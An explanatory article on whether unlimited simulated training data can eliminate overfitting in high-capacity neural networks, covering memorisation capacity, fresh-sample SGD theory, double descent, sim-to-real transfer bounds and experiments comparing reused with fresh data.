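# Can unlimited simulated training data remove overfitting in very high-capacity neural networks?

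## Overfitting, network capacity and simulated data

Overfitting occurs when a model fits its training examples closely but does worse on new examples from the same source. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes an overfitted network as one that has learned the noise in its training data as well as the signal. Large neural networks can easily overfit because they have millions or billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), enough to store a whole dataset. A simulator, meaning any procedure that draws inputs and their labels from a distribution its designer has specified, seems like an obvious remedy. It can produce new labelled examples for as long as there is computing power to run it, so the network never has to train on the same example twice.

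If every training step uses newly simulated examples, a network of any size has no fixed sample to overfit. Error can still remain for other reasons. Training may settle on a poor solution or run out of compute before it reaches a good one. The simulator may produce millions of examples that are all variations on a few situations. It may also model the world inaccurately, which generating more examples would not correct.

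### The basic quantities

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) built a simulator for networks that name the object in a picture. It uses 3D models of objects in 11 categories, with 40 models per category. For each picture, the program places one model against a plain background, randomly chooses a camera position, a viewing direction, a lens angle and one to four lights, and renders the scene. The program already knows the correct label because it chose the model. They rendered 1,000 pictures of each model, nearly half a million in all, and the program could have kept producing new ones indefinitely.

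Suppose a network f trains on a fixed set of n such pictures. Its empirical loss is the average penalty for its answers on those pictures:

L_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the penalty for giving the answer f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. The population loss is the expected penalty on a new picture from the same program, L_D(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The generalization gap, the usual measure of overfitting to a sample, is the population loss minus the empirical loss. When the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the empirical loss is the training error. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, so researchers estimate it from the test error, the error on pictures they kept out of training. With a simulator, they can make that estimate as precise as they like by generating more test pictures.

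An epoch is one pass over a fixed training set. Madan and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 50 epochs, so each network processed each picture 50 times. Fresh-sample training has no epochs because every step uses newly rendered pictures. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) describe this as taking optimiser steps on the population loss instead of the empirical loss.

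A network that misclassifies 40% of both its training pictures and new pictures has no generalization gap but is still a bad network. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, when a network has zero training error, the gap equals its test error, so measuring the gap adds no information. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, call overfitting "an overloaded term" and apply it only when test loss starts to rise while training loss is still falling. By that definition, a network with a large but steady gap is not overfitting, although it is by the usual measure. The choice of definition hardly matters when every batch contains fresh samples, because the loss on each batch, measured before the weight update, is already an estimate of the population loss, so the training and test loss curves cannot separate.

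### How much a large network can memorise

Capacity is the amount of arbitrary information a network can fit, and it grows with the number of parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between picture and label to learn. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data without changing any settings. Inception and AlexNet in the table below are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image; the other two connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

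| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

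All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but on test images they did about as well as guessing among ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, an Inception network still reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, and the Inception network in the table has sixteen times as many.

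Zhang and colleagues kept the random labels fixed from epoch to epoch, and they remark that the network started to fit them only after several passes through the training set. Memorising of this kind needs repetition, so if a simulator attached a random label to a new picture at every step, no network of any size could beat chance on the next batch.

Later work has measured capacity in bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which can be memorised but not generalised from, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got 0.785 from small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on random labels, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the set-up. Neither group measured image networks, but their figures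 allow a rough estimate. A label among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000. Even at the lower rate, a network the size of that Inception model would hold 1.3 million bits, nearly eight times what those labels require. A simulator would exceed that capacity after roughly 390,000 labelled pictures and could keep producing more. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise individual samples less as they learn general patterns.

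### Capacity permits overfitting without forcing it

In the same table, the Inception network trained on the true labels also reached 100% training accuracy, and it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the usual regularisers, which are techniques for discouraging memorisation. Restoring two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. Parameter count does not determine how large the gap between training and test accuracy will be. The three-layer fully connected network has 5% more parameters than Inception and also fits the training set perfectly, but it classifies barely half of the test images correctly.

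Researchers call overfitting "benign" when a perfect fit to the training data does little harm to predictions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes this from tempered overfitting, where predictions are noticeably worse but still roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where the network is wrong everywhere except at the training points. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) prefer the term "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies a bad result. They note that classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error for every data distribution only if the class of functions the network can represent has limited capacity, but this does not imply that a high-capacity network must generalise badly. In their account, the good results remain unexplained because no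 theorem links the simplicity of an individual network to generalisation, as the popular proposal that training prefers simple solutions would require. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that this behaviour is less strange than it is made out to be, and reproduces benign overfitting with simple linear models.

When labels are noisy, a network that fits its training data perfectly will have a gap between its training error and its population error. If the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, a network that reproduces every training label has zero training error and a population error of at least q. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this gap of at least q remains for any quantity of training data. For example, if labels are random enough that even the ideal classifier misses 5%, a perfect fit to ten million examples still leaves a gap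 of at least five percentage points.

A network with spare capacity will not necessarily use it to memorise. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number and found that some generalised without memorising first, even though their estimated capacity exceeded the size of the training set. In their account, the outcome depends on whether a network memorises or generalises faster, and larger networks memorise faster. Repeating the data makes overfitting more likely. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that, in runs of up to 1,000 epochs on fixed text, larger models began to overfit earlier, while models given more unique text began later. Simulated data does not prevent overfitting if it is reused. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on simulated jets, the sprays of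 particles produced by high-energy collisions, and saw large enough networks overfit after repeated passes. Physicists reuse such data because each simulated jet takes computing time to produce.

### An early case with handwritten digits

Training large networks on examples that hardly ever repeat is an older idea than most of this literature. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained five plain fully connected networks, with between 1.34 and 12.11 million weights, on the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. At the start of every epoch, they deformed each original digit anew by rotating or shearing it, stretching it, and applying an elastic distortion that imitates the unsteadiness of hand muscles. The largest network, with about 200 weights per original training image, misclassified 35 of the 10,000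 test digits (0.35%). The best published error rate until then was 0.39%, from a more complicated method.

Cireşan and colleagues credited the "virtually infinite supply" of deformed images for their network's ability to generalise despite its many parameters. The explanation is plausible, because elastic deformation had cut the error from 1.6% to 0.7% in earlier work on a much smaller network, with one layer of 800 hidden units. But Cireşan and colleagues did not train their 12-million-weight network on the undeformed digits, so the paper does not show how much of the result came from the deformations and how much from the network's size. The supply of images was also limited in variety, because every image was a deformed version of one of 60,000 originals, and stretching a 4 written by one person does not reproduce another person's way of writing it.

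### Four questions behind one word

That limitation is a different kind of problem from the one Zhang and colleagues demonstrated, though people call both overfitting. They use the word to cover four questions, and extra simulated data affects the answer to each one differently.

The generalization gap is how much worse a network does on new draws from the simulator than on the examples it trained on. This is the part of overfitting that fresh samples remove. Anyone with access to the simulator can measure the gap by rendering another batch.

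A network with no gap between training and test error may still be far from the lowest error possible within the simulator. Even an ideal classifier makes some mistakes, because two categories can look alike from an unlucky angle. Madan and colleagues' ResNet, a common convolutional network, recognised 75% of new pictures of the models it had trained on. We cannot tell from that number alone whether the other 25% reflects overfitting, poor optimisation or pictures too ambiguous to classify. The ideal error is usually unknown, but Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, created a case where it is known. They trained generative models on simulated jets. These models assign an exact probability to each synthetic jet they produce, which determines the best possible classifier. They then trained an ordinary classifier on 10 million synthetic jets per class.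 It fell well short of the optimum for jets from top quarks, but the shortfall was much smaller for jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons. The size of the top-quark shortfall is in dispute. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) used a different generative model and found the best classifiers within a factor of two of the limit.

Unlimited data does not guarantee that training gets near such a limit. Charton and Kempe describe an arithmetic task on which networks still performed at chance after 600 million examples, nearly all of them new. *Estimating "Realized" Skewness using Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) reports a milder problem from ordinary practice. With training data generated on the fly, replacing the entire batch at every epoch made the loss zigzag, so the method carries over part of the previous data each time.

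Coverage is a separate problem, because a network may not cope with scenarios that the simulator rarely or never draws. Madan and colleagues' program can render unlimited images, but of only 440 objects. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) randomizes the lighting, camera and background, but takes all its cars from 36 downloaded car models. When Madan and colleagues tested on ten new object models per category, their ResNet dropped from 75% to 70%. They read this as evidence against overfitting to the object models used in training. Their transformer networks showed no drop, which supports that reading, but the four convolutional networks lost between five and eight points, which suggests some dependence on the particular shapes.

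Networks can also fail on rare cases within the range the simulator covers. Madan and colleagues started from images that a ResNet classified correctly and searched nearby camera positions. They found a misclassified view in 71% of cases, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of its range. In a much simpler task, separating two blocks of random points in 500 dimensions, networks scored above 99% on random test points but still made errors close to points they classified correctly. Training on ten million examples did not remove those errors. Random samples almost never include such cases, so they barely affect the average error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term "overfitting" to this kind of failure too, listing map layouts and traffic patterns among the things an agent can overfit to. It recommends holding out whole scenarios for testing as well as random seeds.

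The same list includes simulator bugs, which affect what most users care about, whether the network works on real data. Madan and colleagues gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant so that colour and scenery could not reveal the answer, but real photographs have textures and clutter. A network could match the best possible accuracy on every image this simulator can produce and still misread a photograph of a chair in a furnished room. Rendering another million images would not help. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, call the error that remains in such cases the transfer gap.

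## Theory: what training on fresh samples guarantees

Nakkiran and colleagues described training on fresh samples as taking optimiser steps on the population loss. A few lines of algebra justify that description and show when it stops being true. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives the argument for networks that output probabilities, but the same argument holds for any penalty ℓ.

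### Why a fresh example gives an unbiased gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes the average penalty of the current weights w on a small batch of B examples. It then moves w a little in the direction that lowers this average fastest:

L_B(w) = (1/B) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

w_new = w − η · ∇L_B(w)

The gradient ∇L_B(w) lists the slope of the batch loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

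Hold w fixed and let the simulator draw the batch. If the draw does not depend on w, each example comes from the simulator's distribution D, and its expected penalty is by definition the population loss at w. An average of B such penalties has the same expectation:

E[L_B(w) | w] = L_D(w)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and for ordinary losses it makes no difference whether one takes the gradient or the expectation first. So the same holds for the gradients:

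E[∇L_B(w) | w] = ∇L_D(w)

The gradient from any one batch is somewhat off, but the errors average to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. The variance of the errors shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Aitchison concludes that SGD with small enough steps will find a local optimum of the population loss. The number of weights does not appear in the derivation, so the result covers tiny networks as well as those that could memorise an enormous dataset.

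All this requires each new example to be independent of the current weights. On the first pass through the data, the next example has not yet influenced the weights, but by the second pass it has already been used to update them.

Estimating a single average shows the effect. Suppose the simulator draws numbers y with mean μ, and the whole "network" is one weight w with penalty ½(w − y)², whose gradient is w − y. If the step size at the t-th example is 1/t, w equals the sample mean ȳ after n examples. The expected gradient on fresh numbers is ȳ − μ, which is the remaining error, so further steps on them reduce it. The average gradient on the n old numbers is zero whatever μ is, so training on them again cannot remove the error their noise caused.

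Repeating training samples can also do harm when the network is flexible. If a picture is so ambiguous that the correct label is "chair" only 90% of the time, the population loss under the usual logarithmic penalty is lowest when the network assigns "chair" a probability of 90%. But if a fixed training set contains that picture only once, the empirical loss is lowest when the network assigns its label a probability of 100%. Aitchison treats this false certainty as the mark of overfitting.

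Gradients stay unbiased as long as each sample is drawn from D independently of the weights w, even if samples repeat, as they soon would with a simulator that has only a thousand possible outputs. New samples can still give biased gradients for D if their selection depends on w. For example, training a network on the views that Madan and colleagues found it misclassifies would use new examples, but the expected gradient would be that of a distribution weighted towards the network's mistakes. That might be good training, but the guarantee about D would not cover it.

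Training on fresh data does not add to overfitting, but Aitchison cautions that a model that is already overfitted may stay that way if it then trains only briefly on fresh examples.

### What a second pass can cost

For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, theory also bounds how quickly SGD approaches the lowest population loss. After one pass over n examples with a suitable step size, the gap is at most a constant multiple of 1/√n, regardless of the number of weights.

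This guarantee does not require a small generalization gap. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems in which one pass over n examples brings the population loss close to its minimum but leaves the average loss on those examples high, so the model does worse on its training examples than on new ones. Each step moves the weights in a direction that earlier examples penalise but later examples almost certainly do not, so later steps don't correct it. The construction is artificial, with non-smooth losses and a number of weights exponential in n, but it shows that the guarantee concerns population loss, so rescoring old examples after training is the wrong way to check it.

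Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked what happens if training simply continues over the same examples. With the step size that is optimal for one pass, about 1/√n, a single extra pass can raise the excess population loss from order 1/√n to a constant that does not shrink with n. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess after T steps in total is of order

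1/(ηT) + η√T

With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is √2 for every n. Smaller steps help, but even with the best choice of η, the worst case falls only as T^(−1/4), which is much slower than 1/√n when training makes only a few passes over the data. The construction needs only as many dimensions as examples, up to a constant factor, so the problem is not limited to extremely large models.

Reusing data works much better in linear regression than in the worst case. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* measures the value of repetition by the effective reuse rate, which is how many times larger a dataset must be for one pass over it to match K passes over the original.

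A rate equal to K would mean that old examples are as useful as new ones. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) defines the rate by comparing both methods at their best step sizes, so a badly chosen step size cannot distort it. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, k passes over N examples achieve the same order of test error as one pass over kN fresh ones. The general guarantee therefore does not cover a second pass, but that pass may still lower the error.

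### What the gradient argument leaves open

Training with unbiased gradients descends the population loss, but it may end at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a setting with no sampling error. One small network generates the labels, a second network of the same design learns them, and the inputs are standard normal, so the population loss can be calculated exactly. The second network could fit the labels perfectly by copying the first network's weights, but they proved that for networks of 6 to 20 neurons the population loss also has local minima where the error is well above zero. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each size, and it got stuck more often as the networks grew.

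Safran and Shamir found far fewer bad minima when the learner had one neuron more than it needed, and none at the sizes they tried when it had two or more extra. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later analysed a symmetric family of these minima and showed that adding two neurons removes all of them without creating new ones. So the extra parameters that make memorisation possible on a small dataset can make training easier when data is unlimited. For large networks in general, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes the rarity of bad minima as a belief supported by experiments and by proofs in special cases.

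Fresh samples do not guarantee fast learning either. If the true gradient has length 0.001 and the noise from a single example has a typical length of 1, a batch needs a million examples to reduce the noise to the length of the gradient. Charton and Kempe's networks were still at chance after 600 million mostly new examples, which shows that such slowness can matter in practice. The gradient is also unbiased only for the simulator's distribution, not for a real distribution that differs from it.

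### Splitting up the error that remains

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, provide a way to keep these sources of error apart. Let f* be the best possible predictor, f_F the best network of the chosen architecture, f_n the network of that architecture with the lowest empirical loss on n examples, and f the network that training actually produces. Adding and subtracting the same losses gives

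L_D(f) = L_D(f*) + [L_D(f_F) − L_D(f*)] + [L_D(f_n) − L_D(f_F)] + [L_D(f) − L_D(f_n)]

The first term is the label noise, the error that even a perfect predictor makes. The brackets contain the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, in that order.

| Part of the error | Cause | Effect of unlimited simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input does not fully determine the label | None |
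| Approximation error | No network of this architecture matches the best predictor | None, though a larger network can reduce it |
| Estimation error | A finite sample stands in for the whole distribution | Falls to zero for a fixed architecture |
| Optimisation error | Training stops early or settles on a poor solution | No guaranteed reduction |

With a fixed dataset, a larger network lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which is the classical reason to limit capacity. For models with d weights that enter linearly, trained on n samples, a standard bound on the estimation error is proportional to √(d/n), so the bound halves when the data quadruples. If n can grow without limit, the estimation error goes to zero for any fixed d, and the amount of computation required becomes the only remaining reason to keep the network small.

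Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. A fast simulator turns a small-scale problem into a large-scale one. In their analysis of convex problems, SGD is poor at minimising the empirical loss precisely but reaches a given population loss in the least time. Cutting the excess error tenfold takes about ten times as much computation with SGD. With full gradient descent, which processes the whole dataset at every step, it can take over a hundred times as much when the estimation error falls slowly. These rates do not necessarily apply to deep networks, but the decomposition of the excess error does, because it is only arithmetic.

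In fresh-sample training, estimation and optimisation errors are hard to tell apart because nobody computes f_n and each extra step also adds data. A network trained on a million fresh examples has still learned from a finite sample, even though it never reused any of them.

### A regression small enough to solve

A linear regression example isolates the estimation error. Suppose a simulator draws d = 100 standard normal inputs, multiplies each by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds noise of variance s. Let the squares of the true weights also sum to s, so that signal and noise are equally strong. A linear model can represent this rule perfectly, and a computer can find the best fit to any sample, so there is no approximation or optimisation error. The excess error, which is the expected squared error minus the noise variance, equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and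 the true ones. A model that sets every weight to zero has an excess error of s.

With more examples than weights, ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the sample. With fewer, infinitely many choices of weights fit the sample perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). A theorem by Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, gives the expected excess error in both cases:

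- for n ≥ d + 2: s · d/(n − d − 1)
- for n ≤ d − 2: s · (1 − n/d) + s · n/(d − n − 1)

In between, the expected error is infinite. The table compares this exact fit with two alternatives, giving the excess error in units of s.

| Examples | Exact fit | Tuned ridge penalty | One pass of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 10.1 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
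| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.114 |
| 10,100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0103 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 makes the exact fit's excess error more than six times larger. With 200 examples, the fit still does slightly worse than the model with all weights at zero. With 10,100 examples, its excess error is only 1% of the noise variance.

A ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding a multiple of their squared norm to the training loss. With the best multiple, the excess error is close to s · (√(c² + 4) − c)/2, where c = n/d, and it falls with every added example.

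The SGD column uses each example once. If the squared distance from the true weights is currently e, a step of size η changes its expected value to (1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²) · e + η²sd. The best η always reduces e in expectation, by e²/((d + 2)e + sd), and the column's values come from applying this reduction n times, starting from e = s. There is no peak near 100 examples because SGD does not fit the sample exactly. If the step size is above 2/(d + 2), or about 0.02, the expected error grows at every step, even on fresh data.

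### Double descent

The peak in the exact fit's test error comes from noise. With 50 examples and 100 weights, many solutions fit the sample, and some have small weights. With 100 examples there is exactly one solution, and it must reproduce all the noise. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains why this solution has such high error. Just before the peak, a new example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover, with only a small component outside them. To match the example's noisy label, the fit must put a very large weight on that small component. Well beyond 100 examples, an exact match is no longer possible and the noise averages out.

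Nakkiran calls this sample-wise double descent. In his own example, with 1,000 inputs and a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise, the excess error first falls from 1 with no data to about 0.19 at 900 examples. It then rises sharply near 1,000 examples and doesn't return to 0.19 until about 1,054. In the 100-input regression, the error has no early fall because the signal is weaker, so it climbs from the start to the peak.

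The same peak appears when the sample stays fixed and the model grows. In this more familiar form of double descent, error peaks when the model has barely enough parameters to fit its sample, then falls again as the model grows further. Belkin and colleagues considered 40 examples of a quantity that depends on 100 variables, with noise variance 1/25 of the signal's, and fitted models using randomly chosen subsets of the variables. Their formula gives a total squared error of 1.04 with no variables, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100.

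Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied how the effect develops during training. They split the inputs into independent directions and showed that each contributes an error equal to the noise variance divided by the amount the sample varies in that direction. Near the peak, some directions have almost no variation, so they contribute very large errors. These directions are also the slowest to learn, so stopping early helps. When a model has many more weights than examples, some directions have no variation at all, and the weights along them never change. In simulations with nonlinear networks, they again found the worst overtraining where model size matched the training set, and making the network smaller or larger reduced it.

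If a team with a simulator generates a fixed dataset and trains on it until the fit is perfect, a larger dataset could give a worse network than a smaller one when its size falls near the peak in test error. The team can avoid the peak by generating enough data to move well past it. In this regression, a tuned penalty or a single pass through the data also avoids it.

### When more data and larger models provably help

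*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends the ridge result beyond this example to random-feature regression, which amounts to a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Its main theorem is that, with the ridge penalty tuned, adding examples or hidden units never raises the expected test error, and lowers it whenever the model can learn any part of the target. An infinitely wide network of this type is therefore better than any finite one.

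Their formulas also show that both data and width limit how much a network can learn. The formulas break the target into components and assign each a "learnability" between 0 (not learned) and 1 (fully learned). The learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples or the number of hidden units, whichever is smaller. Even with unlimited simulated data, the total for a network with 10,000 hidden units cannot exceed 10,000. Raising that limit would take more hidden units.

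Simon and colleagues proved the theorem only for a formula that approximates the test error, and they derived the formula by assuming that certain quantities behave like Gaussian random variables. The formula closely matched their experiments, including some on CIFAR-10 photographs. The theorem does not cover networks whose hidden layers learn, and without a tuned penalty the peak can return.

They also found tasks on which the best model must fit its training data almost perfectly. For infinitely wide networks, they described each task by two exponents: α, for how quickly the strength of the model's components declines, and β, for how quickly the target's share in those components declines. A near-perfect fit is best when

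relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

Relative noise here means the noise variance divided by the test error of a perfect fit to noiseless data. In the standard image datasets tested, it was low enough that a perfect fit was best, but adding random label noise made a less exact fit preferable. This result depends on the amount of data. If a simulator's labels carry a fixed amount of noise, more examples reduce the test error of the noiseless fit but not the noise variance. The relative noise therefore rises and eventually passes the threshold above which a perfect fit is no longer best.

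### When the target differs from the simulator

None of these results covers a network that trains on simulated data and then works on real data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for that case. For a classifier h that chooses between two labels,

real error(h) ≤ simulated error(h) + ½ · divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much simulated and real inputs differ, based on how often pairs of available classifiers disagree on each. It is twice the largest difference between the two disagreement rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of simulated and real error that any single available classifier achieves. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both simulated and real inputs.

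Suppose a network has an error of 1% on simulated data, half the divergence is 6% and λ is 3%. The bound on the real error is then 10%. Unlimited simulated data can at best remove the 1%, which lowers the bound to 9%.

Researchers can estimate a closely related divergence without real labels by training a classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ requires real labels. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of real and simulated data, weighting the error on labelled real examples by a and the error on simulated examples by 1 − a. This multiplies the mismatch penalty by 1 − a, but a small real sample brings back estimation error.

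For very large networks the bound is often too loose to be useful. If the available networks can separate every simulated image from every real one, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound exceeds 100%. The network may still work well on real images, since an upper bound above 100% is consistent with any error rate.

A simulator can be wrong in two ways, which affect different terms of the bound. Madan and colleagues' plain chairs have the right labels but do not look like real chairs, which mainly increases the divergence. A simulator with realistic inputs but a faulty labeling rule has no divergence. If its labels are wrong for 4% of inputs, λ is at least 4%, and a network that learns the simulator perfectly will be wrong on exactly those inputs.

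The 100-input regression shows the same thing in exact numbers. Keep the inputs and the noise as they were, but let the real weights differ from the simulator's by a squared distance of 0.04s. With more than 101 simulated examples, the expected excess error on real data is

s · 100/(n − 101) + 0.04s

The first part is sampling error, which falls towards zero as n, the number of examples, grows. The second is the transfer gap, which comes from the simulator's error and does not depend on n. The two are equal at 2,601 examples, and beyond that the transfer gap is larger. The total is 0.05s at 10,100 examples and 0.0401s at a million.

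Real data with the same noise would have no such floor. Least squares trained on 2,602 real examples would beat an unlimited supply of simulated ones. With only 200 real examples, least squares would have an excess error of 1.01s, about 25 times the simulator's floor.

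## Experiments comparing reused with fresh training examples

For the 100-input regression, the error can be calculated from formulas, both with a reused sample and with fresh examples. Nobody has such formulas for deep networks, so researchers train the same network twice, once with many passes over a fixed set of examples and once on examples that never repeat. If both runs use the same settings and number of steps, any systematic difference in test error comes from the reuse.

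### Fifty thousand pictures against five million

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. They needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they built CIFAR-5m, a set of six million synthetic images in the same ten classes. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. One run trained on 50,000 of these images for up to 100 epochs, and the other trained on five million images once each. At full length, both runs took about 39,000 steps with 128 images per step.

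They then split the test error of the reused-data run into two parts:

test error (reused) = test error (fresh) + bootstrap error

The bootstrap error is the extra test error that comes from reusing pictures. The name comes from a statistical method that simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from an old one. Suppose the reused-data run has a training error of 1% and a test error of 15%, while the matching fresh-data run has a test error of 13%. The generalization gap is 14 percentage points (15 − 1), but the bootstrap error is only 2 points (15 − 13).

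Nakkiran and colleagues randomly sampled 500 convolutional networks, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, from a large family of designs. The test errors of the reused-data and fresh-data runs were often within 3% of each other, although the fresh-data run used a hundred times as many different pictures. Fresh data necessarily removed the generalization gap, but over the same number of training steps it did little to improve classification of new pictures.

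The most striking case is a fully connected network with 1.17 billion weights, over 23,000 for each of the 50,000 training pictures. It was compared with a convolutional network with 6.6 million weights, and it can represent every function that the smaller network can. Both fitted the 50,000 pictures almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new pictures. Overfitting in the larger network does not explain this gap, because its test error was nearly the same when it trained on fresh pictures. It learned more slowly than the convolutional network, whether or not the pictures repeated.

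Nakkiran and colleagues also trained networks to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. They compared training on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs with training on 155,000 photographs for just under 8 epochs, and the test errors were again close. The run with 155,000 photographs only approximated fresh data, because it reused each photograph several times with different cropping.

### What the small difference depends on

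Nakkiran and colleagues stopped both runs before 100 epochs if the reused-data run reached 1% training error. By then, the reused-data model classified almost all its training images correctly, and its test error stayed flat if training continued. The fresh-data model would have kept improving, so without the stopping rule the bootstrap error (the gap between the two models' test errors) would have grown.

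The researchers also varied the size of the fixed training set for a ResNet-18. Each run stayed fairly close to the fresh-data curve until it reached 1% training error, and runs with more images took longer to get there. Extra data helped mainly by prolonging useful training. A simulator can prolong it indefinitely, but a team that can run only 39,000 steps may gain little from one.

The small difference also depends on how one measures error. Nakkiran and colleagues mainly compared soft-errors. The soft-error on a picture is one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose pictures of a certain kind show a chair 90% of the time and a stool 10% of the time. An ideal network gives "chair" a probability of 90% and "stool" 10%, so it always answers "chair" and is wrong 10% of the time. Its average soft-error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

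A network that has fitted every noisy label may instead answer "chair" with near certainty on 90% of new pictures of this kind and "stool" on the rest. Its ordinary error and soft-error are then both 18%. The ideal network has the same soft-error but makes only a little more than half as many mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft-error partly to avoid this discrepancy. In their experiments, the difference in ordinary error was often reasonably small too, though less consistently.

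Test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, differed greatly between the two runs. Fitting the same pictures almost perfectly makes the weights grow and pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, even on new pictures. With fresh pictures, the probabilities stayed more moderate. Fresh data is therefore much more useful for getting reliable probabilities than for just picking the most likely label.

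The difference in soft-error was larger when the fixed set was small and when Nakkiran and colleagues left out data augmentation (random changes to each picture). Their main runs on CIFAR-5m shifted pictures by up to four pixels in each direction and flipped half of them. This allows 162 versions of each picture, about 75 of which would appear in 100 epochs, so the reused pictures were not exact repeats. Augmentation helped mostly by delaying when the reused-data run fitted its training set. On fresh pictures, it made little difference to a ResNet and significantly harmed two older designs.

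Reusing examples can also raise error in simple models. In a regression with 1,000 inputs, training on fresh data gave a much lower error than reusing 20 examples. The difference was small when Nakkiran and colleagues used 100 examples and replaced the labels with their signs, a rule that no linear model can match. They also warn that the difference can be large when test error rises and falls during training.

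### Later comparisons on images and text

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet photographs and web text. The reused-data runs again followed the fresh-data curves at first, then fell behind by an amount that depended on the batch size. Small batches eventually gave better results than large ones with reused data, while large batches were better after any given number of steps with fresh data.

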